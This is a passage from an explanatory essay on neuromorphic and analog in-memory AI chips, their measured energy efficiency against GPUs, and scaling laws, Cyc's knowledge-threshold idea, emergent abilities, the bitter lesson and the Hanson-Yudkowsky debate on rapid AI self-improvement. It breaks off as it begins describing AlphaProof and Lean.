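The grid does all four multiplications and both additions at once. A conductance can't be negative, so designers often use two columns for each neuron and subtract one column's current from the other's. Subtracting column 1 from column 2 gives a neuron with weights of +20 and −20 and an output of 8 − 6 = 2 microamps.

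The cells are often memristors, components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them and persists when the power is off. In one type, a voltage pulse forms or breaks a thin conducting filament. In phase-change memory, a pulse of heat switches the material between a conductive crystalline state and a more resistive disordered one. Mixtures of the two states can store intermediate weights.

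Real cells don't hold their weights exactly. The same pulse leaves two cells with slightly different conductances, so the 10-microsiemens cell above might end up at 11, and column 1 would give 6.2 microamps. The chip can read the cell and correct it with further pulses, which takes extra time. Random noise also changes the current slightly at every reading, and reprogramming can't remove it.

Phase-change cells also drift, because the disordered material slowly settles. Their conductance falls roughly as

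G(t) = G(1 second) × t^(−ν)

With ν = 0.05, a plausible value, a cell keeps about 57 percent of its conductance after a day. Because ν differs from cell to cell, the chip cannot fully correct for the drift by multiplying all its outputs by one factor.

The rest of the system is usually digital, so the chip must convert input numbers into voltages and output currents into numbers. An n-by-n grid does n² multiplications for 2n conversions, which is one multiplication per conversion in the small grid above and 128 in a 256-by-256 grid. Larger grids need fewer conversions per multiplication, but they accumulate more errors and lose more voltage along the wires. Each extra bit of precision doubles the number of current levels that the output converter must distinguish.

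IBM's HERMES, a research chip with 64 phase-change crossbars, uses about four times as much energy per operation in its precise mode as in its fast mode. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) gives its efficiency as 9.76 trillion operations per joule in the fast mode and 2.48 trillion in the precise mode. The paper lists Nvidia's H100 GPU at 5.65 trillion, but that peak assumes that half of the network's weights are zero. Without that assumption, the H100 performs about 2.8 trillion, so HERMES in its precise mode is roughly as efficient. HERMES uses an older manufacturing process than the H100, so a newer version might do better, although analog circuits gain less than digital ones from smaller components. Yousefzadeh points out that analog circuits need a complete redesign for each new process and become more sensitive to noise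 as they shrink.

### How such chips learn

The simplest way to get a spiking network is to train an ordinary one and convert it. Each ordinary neuron becomes a spiking neuron whose spike count represents the original output. A neuron can fire between 0 and T times in T steps, so three steps give four possible values, or two bits, and matching an eight-bit output takes 255 steps. Conversion can preserve accuracy well, but the converted network often needs a lot of time and energy to run.

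Training a spiking network directly is harder. The usual method works backward from the error and depends on how much a small change in each neuron's input would change its output. A spiking neuron's output nearly always stays the same. At step 3 of the run above, for example, V was 0.813, and a slightly larger input would still have produced no spike. Training programs therefore replace the abrupt step with a smooth surrogate gradient in the backward pass, while the forward pass still uses real spikes. The formula 1 − |V − 1|, for instance, gives that neuron a slope of 0.813, so training can adjust its weights even though it fell just short of firing. The program also has to go back through every time step, which makes training slow on GPUs.

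Brains seem to use more local rules. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a connection gets stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weaker if it fires just after. A typical rule for strengthening is

change in weight = A × e^(−Δt/τ)

where Δt is the gap between the spikes. If A is 0.01 and τ is 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds adds 0.006 and a gap of 40 adds only 0.001. The chip needs just the two neurons' spike times, so it can apply the rule beside the stored weight. But the rule picks up regular patterns without any information about whether the network's answer was right. Three-factor rules add a reward or error signal, and Intel's Loihi chips have circuits for both kinds.

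SpiNNaker2 can also run gradient-based training, because its neurons are programs on small general-purpose cores. Scholze and colleagues report that one such method used 31 percent as much energy per training step as an RTX 4070, a gaming GPU. Another trained a network to recognize spoken keywords with an eighth of the energy of a V100 GPU, but much more slowly.

Most neuromorphic chips do no training, as Katti and colleagues note. Users train the network on GPUs and then copy it to the chip. For analog chips, engineers often add simulated noise during training so that the network learns to tolerate imperfect cells.

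### The machines and what they have run

The best-known systems differ in what they contain and in the tests their builders chose:

| System | Hardware | Neurons | Power | What it has run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker2 | one chip, 152 cores | 150,000 | 0.24–2.2 W | Gesture recognition, 92.0% correct |
| Loihi 2 (Intel) | one chip | up to 1 million | 1.5–2.5 W | Part of a small language model |
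| Hala Point (Intel) | 1,152 Loihi 2 chips | 1.15 billion | up to 2,600 W | Speed tests on ordinary networks |
| NorthPole (IBM) | one chip per card | none; not a spiking chip | under 55 W per card | Language model with 8 billion weights, on 84 cards |
| Darwin Monkey (Zhejiang University) | 960 chips | over 2 billion | about 2,000 W | Simulations of animal brains |
| DarwinWafer (Zhejiang University) | 64 chips on one wafer | 150 million | about 100 W | Simulations of zebrafish and mouse brains |

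SpiNNaker2's gesture test used a camera that reports only changes in brightness, which suits a spiking network. The network had 7,859 neurons and used 0.74 joules for one second of recording. It scored 94.0 percent when run in ordinary software on full recordings of about six seconds, but the chip did not have room to store recordings that long. The Dresden group has since built a machine with 35,000 of the chips, enough for about 5 billion neurons at the same density. The group is still writing the software to use it at full scale.

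Neuron counts are a poor measure of ability. By Patel and Singh's figures, Darwin Monkey has about 50 connections per neuron, while a human brain has thousands. Results from brain simulations are also hard to compare with other benchmarks. In *DarwinWafer*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) simulated two zebrafish brains on each chip and one mouse brain across 32 chips. The correlations they report, 0.896 for the zebrafish and 0.645 for the mouse, measure how closely the simulations reproduced the animals' brain connectivity, not how well they performed a task. Their efficiency figures are not quite consistent. At 4.9 picojoules per operation, the wafer's peak of 64 trillion operations per second would require about 314 watts, three times its stated power.

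In July 2026 a team led by Peking University announced a memristor chip that was up to 478 times as fast as an Nvidia A100 at cortical surface reconstruction, the building of a three-dimensional model of the folded surface of a patient's brain. A neural network determines how each point on a surface should move, and a solver moves the points in small steps, checking the error and adjusting the step size as it goes. The chip does the arithmetic in phase-change memory and uses a controlled form of drift in the calculation.

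*A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (Cai, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports a speed-up of 50 to 478 times over the A100, based on "hardware measurements and simulations". One iteration takes 2.12 milliseconds. *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026) reports that the chip can reconstruct a brain surface in under half a second, which could help surgeons during an operation. The title of the university's announcement, *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026), is misleading. The chip models the shape of a brain quickly, and the result does not suggest that it could run a chatbot 478 times as fast as a GPU.

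### Language models

In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran one of the repeated blocks of a language model with 370 million weights on a Loihi 2 chip. The model avoids multiplication by restricting almost all its weights to three values (negative, zero and positive), and it replaces the growing key-value cache with a memory of fixed size. The team estimated that the whole model would generate 41.5 tokens per second at 405 millijoules per token. A model of similar size on a Jetson, Nvidia's small computer for robots and other devices, generated 14.3 tokens per second at 723 millijoules per token.

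The Jetson ran a different kind of model, so the comparison doesn't separate the chip's contribution from the model's. The Loihi model was also weak. After its numbers were adapted to the chip, it averaged 39.8 percent on six multiple-choice tests where guessing would score about 33. A conventional model trained the same way scored 41.1 percent, and Qwen2, with 500 million weights and better training, scored 51.1.

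A small language model whose neurons send a signal only when their value passes a threshold used 65 millijoules per inference on the SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic chip. An Nvidia A100 GPU used 1.19 joules, 18 times as much, but finished eight times as fast.

NorthPole, a digital chip that does ordinary matrix arithmetic without spikes, has run much larger models. It has 224 megabytes of memory, of which 192 are spread among its 256 cores and the rest hold inputs and outputs. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes running IBM's Granite model, with 8 billion weights, on 84 chips. The system served 28 users at once and took 2.8 milliseconds per token for each. It used 10.0 kilowatts to produce about 10,000 tokens per second, or roughly one joule per token. With four-bit weights, the model averaged 56.8 on 19 benchmarks,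 compared with 56.4 for the original. IBM had to retrain the model for up to two weeks on eight H100 GPUs to recover that accuracy.

The largest spiking language models were trained on GPUs rather than neuromorphic chips. *SpikingBrain* (2025) describes models with 7 and 76 billion weights that a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences trained on GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. For *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), Pan, Zhuang and colleagues converted an existing model, Qwen3-4B, into a partly spiking one with 5 billion weights. The conversion took under 7,000 hours of A100 time, and the new model kept more than 95 percent of the original's average score on general benchmarks. They report a power saving of about 47 percent on a neuromorphic chip, based on simulation.

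Spiking models can be inefficient on a GPU, which is built for dense arithmetic. In tests for *SymbolicLight V1* (2026), a spiking model with 194 million weights ran at a quarter of the speed of a GPT-2 model of similar size on the same GPU and, by a rough estimate, used three times the energy per token.

### Testing the efficiency claims

How much energy a neuromorphic chip saves depends heavily on the task. Scholze and colleagues ran six layers from ordinary networks on SpiNNaker2, an A100 and a Jetson, all with eight-bit numbers. The energy in millijoules was:

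| Layer | SpiNNaker2 | A100 | Jetson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, small | 0.064 | 1.332 | 1.019 |
| Fully connected, larger | 0.755 | 2.648 | 1.494 |
| Convolution 1 | 2.195 | 7.041 | 3.833 |
| Convolution 2 | 2.339 | 4.599 | 2.570 |
| Matrix by matrix, small | 2.429 | 1.590 | 1.165 |
| Matrix by matrix, larger | 17.073 | 4.176 | 7.998 |

The A100 draws more than 100 watts even when a job is too small to keep it busy, so SpiNNaker2 uses far less energy on the first layer. On the last layer, the GPU can reuse each weight many times, and it finishes about 700 times as fast with a quarter of the energy. Chatbots spend most of their computation on work like this when they process long prompts or serve many users together. Abreu and colleagues found the same pattern when processing a text of 16,000 tokens. An H100 used 0.9 millijoules per token, compared with an estimated 3.7 on Loihi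 2.

Many headline ratios come from comparisons with old GPUs on tiny tasks. In *All On-Board* (2026), Loihi 2 learned CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart in which only four numbers describe each situation. A V100S, a GPU from 2019, used about a thousand times as much energy. The researchers left that run out of their main comparison because a like-for-like test would have needed custom GPU code. Even a recent GPU can be a poor baseline if its software is slow. In Abreu and colleagues' test, the H100 wrote 13.4 tokens per second with the same model as Loihi 2. Its memory could deliver all the model's weights more than 4,000 times a second, so the delay must have come mostly from software. The reported energy advantage over the H100, at least a factor of 14, is therefore hard to attribute to the hardware alone.

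Energy comparisons also depend on which parts of the system are measured. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), SpiNNaker2 computed each step of a simulation 100 to 1,000 times as fast as ordinary processors and GPUs, but communicating with the chip took 10 to 100 times as much energy as the other machines used. A longer run would spread the energy used to load the network over more steps, though a device that exchanges data constantly would keep using energy for communication. NorthPole's host computers also add a lot. In an earlier test, 16 cards drew 672 watts. At that rate, 84 cards would draw about 3.5 kilowatts, but the complete system used 10 kilowatts.

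Estimates can differ widely from measurements. Katti and colleagues list SpiNNaker2 at 6.4 trillion operations per joule, a figure from a 2019 paper. Scholze and colleagues measured at most 2.77 trillion on the finished chip. *Neuromorphic computing for anomaly detection in a laser powder bed fusion process* (2025) multiplies the number of operations by published figures for energy per operation to estimate the energy used by a small network that looks for faults in metal 3D printing. The estimates are 0.6 microjoules for the GPU, 0.8 for Loihi and 22 for SpiNNaker2. This method probably underestimates the GPU's energy use, because the GPU would waste most of its power on such a small job. In Yousefzadeh's comparison on another small network, SpiNNaker2 instead used less energy than the first Loihi, at 7.1 microjoules against 372.

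James Knight and Thomas Nowotny showed in 2018 that a GPU could simulate even the spiking neurons in a patch of cortex faster than the original SpiNNaker, and with less energy. Both kinds of chip have improved since then. The evidence still supports an advantage for neuromorphic hardware when the input is sparse, the network fits on the chip and answers are needed one at a time, as in a battery-powered sensor.

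### Why frontier training stays on GPUs

Training a frontier model is close to the worst case for these chips. Each training step processes a huge batch of text, so a GPU can fetch a weight once and use it thousands of times. The memory wall, which in-memory chips are designed to avoid, therefore matters much less in training than when a chatbot writes one token at a time for one user.

Model size is another obstacle. A Loihi 2 chip holds about 120 million connections, so a model with a trillion weights would need more than 8,000 chips, or seven Hala Points, just to store them. Training requires storing several more numbers for each weight. NorthPole, which is designed only to run trained models, would need 440 cards for a model with 120 billion weights and, by the same ratio, about 3,700 for a trillion.

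The chips are also slow by data-centre standards. Each SpiNNaker2 chip peaks at 4.6 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so at peak the 35,000 chips in Dresden do about as much arithmetic as 70 Nvidia B200s do at higher precision. Patel and Singh cite a public estimate of 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, a 2023 model. The Dresden machine would take two years to do that many, even if every chip ran at its peak throughout.

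Pan and colleagues add that spiking neurons are poorly suited to large-scale training. Each time step depends on the potential left by the previous one, so a GPU can't process all the steps at once, and a spike carries too little information for precise weight updates. Their model uses simplified neurons during training and converts the values into spikes only when it runs. Training creates a further problem for analog memory because it changes the weights repeatedly, and each change requires another imprecise pulse that wears down the cell.

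Katti and colleagues argue that conventional circuits are approaching a minimum of about 0.1 picojoules per operation and that the energy spent on moving data will make a new design necessary. By their account, doubling the size of a conventional system multiplies the energy needed to move data by about eight. Spreading memory across the chip reduces that factor to four, and stacking layers of memory could bring it below three if the signals are sparse enough to keep the stack cool. The stacks would need memory cells that store several bits each, but most commercial versions of these new memories store only one bit per cell.

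Scholze and colleagues expect more from new model designs. Some of these activate only a few of a very large number of small sub-networks for each token, an irregular pattern that suits chips like SpiNNaker2 but not GPUs. This route seems more promising because it doesn't need a new kind of memory cell, but developers still choose designs that train well on GPUs. For the near future, Katti and colleagues expect neuromorphic chips to be used in robots, drones and sensors, running networks trained on GPUs.

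## How capability grows in each approach

Developers keep buying digital accelerators because larger training runs have improved neural networks with unusual regularity. The builders of large knowledge bases expected that a system with enough hand-written knowledge would start to learn the rest on its own.

### The scaling law for networks

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in seven has a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95.

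Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from limited model size and limited data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the fitted values as A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34, β ≈ 0.28 and E ≈ 1.69.

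Training compute is roughly C ≈ 6ND, which is two operations per weight to process each token and about four more to work out the corrections. Hoffmann's team applied this to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations

The table compares Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier model that used about the same compute, and with two hypothetical larger runs.

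| Model | Weights | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| 10 times Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.865 |
| 100 times Chinchilla's compute | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |

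Every tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of the avoidable loss, so steady progress requires exponentially growing budgets.

The law implied that Gopher was four times too large for its compute budget. The team trained Chinchilla to test this, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent, over seven points more than Gopher.

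An earlier law, published by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, had misled the field. They advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended multiplying both by about 3.2. They attributed much of the difference to the earlier team's use of the same training schedule for runs of every length.

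The newer formula also has limits. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap grows between the runs used to fit it and the run being predicted, so the last row of the table is a rough guide at best.

### The knowledge threshold

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) started with evidence from expert systems. One was DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules. One compound had 42,867,912 possible structures. Rules about chemical bonds cut the number to about 14.7 million, rules about mass spectra and basic chemistry cut it to about 1.07 million, and rules for a further kind of measurement left exactly one. Without the rules, searching 43 million times as fast would have taken 43 million processors.

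They claimed that within a single task, each added piece of knowledge improves the program more than the last until it matches an ordinary practitioner, often after 50 to 1,000 rules. After that, new rules mostly cover rare cases.

Their larger claim concerned learning in general. The more a system knows, the faster it can learn. People type in knowledge at a roughly constant rate, while reading starts slowly and speeds up. Suppose people add h entries a year and reading adds a fraction r of the K entries already there. Reading overtakes typing when

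K = h / r

If h is 100,000, the crossover comes at a million entries when r is 10 percent and at ten million when r is 1 percent. Lenat and Feigenbaum gave no value for r and estimated the target from how much people know. In one estimate, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky supposed that a person stores four lasting memories an hour until adulthood, or 800,000 over 200,000 hours. Lenat and Feigenbaum forecast that a knowledge base of under a million entries would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade to build, and that a second decade of reading would bring human-level breadth.

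Those dates and budgets were testable, and Cyc missed them, but the threshold itself was much harder to test. Lenat and Feigenbaum placed every program written by then on the flat left end of the learning curve, where more knowledge makes almost no visible difference, so a project approaching the threshold would look the same as one that would never reach it. By contrast, a laboratory can check a scaling law by training a few small models and predicting the performance of the next one, and it learns of a mistake within weeks.

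The idea that knowledge makes learning easier may still be partly right, since large language models can learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, which small ones do badly. But the large models got their knowledge by training on text, without a hand-coding stage first. Lenat and Feigenbaum had thought that stage unavoidable, and had listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among researchers' vain hopes.

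### Do abilities appear suddenly?

A developer can't tell from a smooth loss curve when a model will be able to add or write a proof. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of what they called emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply.

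Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump often comes from the scoring. If an answer has ten tokens and the test gives credit only when all ten are right, the score is the accuracy per token raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy per token | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers right | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 59.9% | 90.4% |

The first row rises steadily, while the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer's team found that over 92 percent of the claimed cases of sudden improvement in one large collection of tests used one of two all-or-nothing metrics. When the team gave partial credit for the same kind of answers, most of the jumps disappeared.

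*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar effect into a statistical model of 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks. The expected score is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the S-shaped formula that turned the blood-culture neuron's sum into a probability. The best models gained about 0.55 units of C a year. On a benchmark with a slope of 5, chosen for illustration, that steady gain would raise the score from 0.4 percent to 6, 50 and then 94 percent in successive years.

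However, a partly correct proof doesn't help someone who needs a correct one, so a sudden rise in fully correct answers can matter even if the underlying skill grew smoothly. Lewis (2026) adds in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those on a thermometer, so neither the smooth curve nor the sharp one is the true shape of progress.

Later experiments support parts of both positions. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that models stayed near chance on several tests until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. The pattern persisted under smoother metrics, which the scoring explanation doesn't predict. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained models further on material like the test questions, and found that the apparent jumps then occurred in smaller models and were more gradual. Some of the suddenness had come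 from differences in how familiar the models were with the type of question.

OpenAI's chief scientist has since tied abilities to particular levels of loss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. (The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, so these levels are not comparable with Chinchilla's.)

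But pretraining loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards successful answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, sets the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on a capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
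| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o1 and o3 but scored lower than both, which were trained with far more reinforcement learning. A forecast based only on text-prediction loss would have ranked the three models incorrectly.

Even the rate at which pretraining loss falls can change. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A scaling law predicts loss from compute and data for a given training method, so it can't predict when someone will find a better method.

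### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019) argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge, "and by a large margin", because computation keeps getting cheaper. Computers hardly change during a two-year project, so adding an expert's knowledge is the quickest way to better results. Over a decade computers improve enormously, and a program built around that knowledge often can't make use of them. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He also argues that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, and that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering them. If he is right, Cyc was the wrong kind of project from the start, because it relied on knowledge written by hand.

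The chess example shows that Sutton's lesson applies to symbolic systems too. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, searched explicit board positions by stated rules and used an evaluation function that its designers tuned with grandmasters' help. It still fits Sutton's account because its strength came largely from searching about 200 million positions a second.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected within days that learning systems still depended on human knowledge, but in a different place. People designed image networks around the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture, and they collected and labelled the training photographs. Language models strengthen his objection because their training text contains an enormous amount of human knowledge. Sutton can reply that nobody had to analyse that text and turn it into rules, the step that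 limited Cyc.

The complaint that the lesson works better in hindsight than as a guide is harder to answer. The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, was a human invention. Sutton's supporters count it as a general method because it improved with scale, but researchers had many methods that looked general in advance, and the hardware lottery affected which of them could scale. The economist Brad DeLong, in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025), asks for which problems the lesson holds. It should hold least where examples are scarce and people can change the facts by deciding to. When DEC released a new component, there were no past orders to learn from, but an engineer could write the rule that day.

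### Hardware growth and better algorithms

Cheaper computation is only part of recent progress. Ho and colleagues separate the two sources with the formula

C = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, each trained by a single recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. For models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

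If these figures are right, algorithms account for just over half of the yearly gain of 0.55. Training compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year to produce the remaining 0.25. But the estimate of k is weak. The yearly efficiency gain is 4-fold when estimated from the Llama 2 family and 20-fold from Llama 3.1. The full range runs from 1, which would mean that algorithms contributed almost nothing, to 50.

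Kaplan, of Anthropic, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capability, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ training operations. This is Anthropic's account of its own models and may not apply to its competitors. Total computing capacity has also kept growing, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the rise at 2.6 times in a year.

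Gains from computing power and from better algorithms depend on each other. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2.8 million GPU hours for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* attributes much of DeepSeek's efficiency to better algorithms, but finds that the most important ones work best at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the problem with invented numbers. A design that activates only part of the network for each token might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A laboratory that could afford only the small run might well discard the design.

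### Hanson and Yudkowsky: content or architecture?

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how AI would grow. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchange. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights into the architecture of intelligence to produce a system that could improve its own design, with each improvement making the next one easier. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his forecast of "a fast, local increase in capability" over weeks or hours, which he called "foom".

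Hanson thought that intelligence came mainly from a large stock of content and many modest tools. He admired Cyc, and took from Lenat's work on EURISKO the lesson that "architecture is overrated" and that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, he pointed out that science began without any change in the human brain, but needed enough people communicating with one another. He also noted that most AI researchers spend their time collecting small insights.

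| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does ability come from? | Accumulated content and many small tools | A few insights into architecture | One general architecture, trained on a vast amount of content |
| How fast does it grow? | Gradually, across the economy | In weeks or hours, once self-improvement starts | Over years, with accelerations in 2024 and 2026 |
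| How local is it? | Many parties, each building on the others' work | One project far ahead of the rest | Several companies, usually within months of each other |

Yudkowsky was more accurate about how AI systems would acquire content. Hardly anyone expects to reach general intelligence by typing in facts, and one simple design now handles text, images and computer code. Hanson was more accurate about the importance of content and the pace of progress so far. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 capability units of each other, or four to five months of progress at the usual rate. Successive models have improved through many small changes as well as more compute, which is closer to Hanson's picture of research.

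It is too early to conclude that Hanson was right about speed, because the main disagreement, about what happens when AI does the research, remains open. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, but says AI cannot yet design its own successor unaided. More code need not mean proportionally more progress. METR examined the question with inside access in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how close the company is to the feedback loop Yudkowsky described.

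### Could new chips cause a sudden jump?

A hardware overhang exists when the available hardware could support far more capable AI than the current software achieves. A new algorithm could then cause a jump without any new chips. The brain-inspired version reverses the order. Suppose developers already have powerful algorithms but can't afford to run them widely, and a neuromorphic chip then arrives that does the same work with a tenth of the energy. The argument goes as follows:

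1. Developers move existing models to the new chip.
2. The same power supply now runs ten times as many copies, or lets each copy reason for ten times as long.
3. Some copies work on AI research and find better algorithms.
4. Developers train the next models on the new chips, with ten times the compute.

Ho's formula gives a rough estimate of the last step's effect. Ten times the training compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units, about eight months of progress at the recent rate. A hundred times the compute would add about 17 months of progress. Either gain would matter a great deal in a close race, but neither alone would be nearly as large as Yudkowsky's foom. A larger jump would have to come from the AI researchers in step 3.

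Porting software to the new chips is the first obstacle. Researchers had to redesign or retrain the language models they ran on Loihi 2 and NorthPole. AI can now write much of the necessary code, so this obstacle is smaller than it was a few years ago and will probably keep shrinking.

Manufacturing is slower to change. If chips with ten times the efficiency drew 1 percent of data-centre power in their first year, total computing capacity would rise by only 9 percent. At a 10 percent share it would rise by 90 percent, less than a normal year's growth. Ordinary accelerators would also improve, and if their efficiency rose by 40 percent a year, a tenfold lead would shrink to 3.6-fold in three years unless the new chips improved too.

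The strongest objection is that today's neuromorphic chips cannot train a frontier model, because they hold too few weights and the analog ones change them too imprecisely. They could run more copies of an existing model but would not provide the extra training compute in step 4. A jump in capability is more plausible if the algorithm comes after the hardware, because developers can install new software on millions of existing GPUs within days.

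### Speed, predictability and who can take part

A knowledge base written by people grows about as fast as its staff does. Its managers can predict fairly well what the next thousand rules will cost, and for a narrow task they can test how many cases those rules cover. They have no comparable way to predict when general intelligence will follow. Neural networks grow much faster. Researchers can predict a network's loss from one training run to the next, but they can predict its abilities less reliably, and they can hardly predict when the next algorithmic advance will come.

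A specialist with an ordinary computer can write a useful expert system, while a frontier network requires a data centre. At 40 percent of peak speed, 10,000 Nvidia B200s would take just over four months to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Those chips are a small share of the world's supply, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates at the equivalent of 16 million H100 GPUs at the end of 2025. Many large companies and governments could afford such a run if they had the algorithms. Finding those algorithms takes many additional experiments, which favours the companies that already have the most chips.

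Later developers then need less hardware to reach the same capability. After two years, it will take about 280 of those chips running for four months if efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, 625 at Llama 2's fourfold rate, and only 25 at Llama 3.1's twentyfold rate. Broad knowledge bases have not become easier to reproduce in this way, because anyone who wanted to match Cyc without copying it had to repeat most of the labour. Language models may now reduce that labour, but a knowledge base they write will depend on progress in neural networks.

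## Systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning

Language models can draft entries for a knowledge base, and algebra programs can do calculations for language models. Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks and symbolic programs by design. The strongest results so far are in mathematics, where a symbolic program can check every step that a neural network generates.

### Four ways to divide the work

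| Arrangement | The network's part | The symbolic part | Mistakes that can get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose and check | Suggests a move or a proof step | Searches and checks | The statement checked is not the one intended |
| Write for a solver | Turns a question into code or logic | Runs the code or solves the logic | A mistranslated question |
| Consult a knowledge base | Looks up facts and words the answer | Stores the facts | An outdated entry, or a fact used wrongly |
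| Rules in training | Learns from examples and rules together | Measures how far the outputs break the rules | A broken rule in a new case |

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, is an early example of a system that uses a neural network to guide a symbolic search. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* puts the full tree of Go moves at about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, far too many to search. AlphaGo's network picked out promising moves, and the program searched only those.

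The Program-Aided Language (PAL) model translates a question into code, which a separate solver runs. Suppose a doctor asks how much of a drug a 62-kilogram patient will need at 15 milligrams per kilogram every 12 hours for a week. The language model writes a line of Python, 62 × 15 × 2 × 7, and Python returns 13,020 milligrams. Python multiplies reliably, but if the model misreads "every 12 hours" as once a day, the result will be half the correct amount.

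Logic tensor networks apply rules during training. Each statement gets a truth value between 0 and 1, which lets the training program measure how badly the network breaks a rule. Take the rule "if the patient has a primary bacteremia, the infection is real". If the network gives the condition a value of a = 0.9 and the conclusion b = 0.6, a common formula scores the rule as

1 − a + ab = 1 − 0.9 + 0.54 = 0.64

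The shortfall of 0.36 counts as error, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. But after training, nothing checks new answers against the rule.

### AlphaProof, step by step

Lean is a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. Users build a proof with tactics, small programs that each change the list of goals still to be proved. Lean turns the result into a complete chain of basic logical steps, which a small program called the kernel checks.

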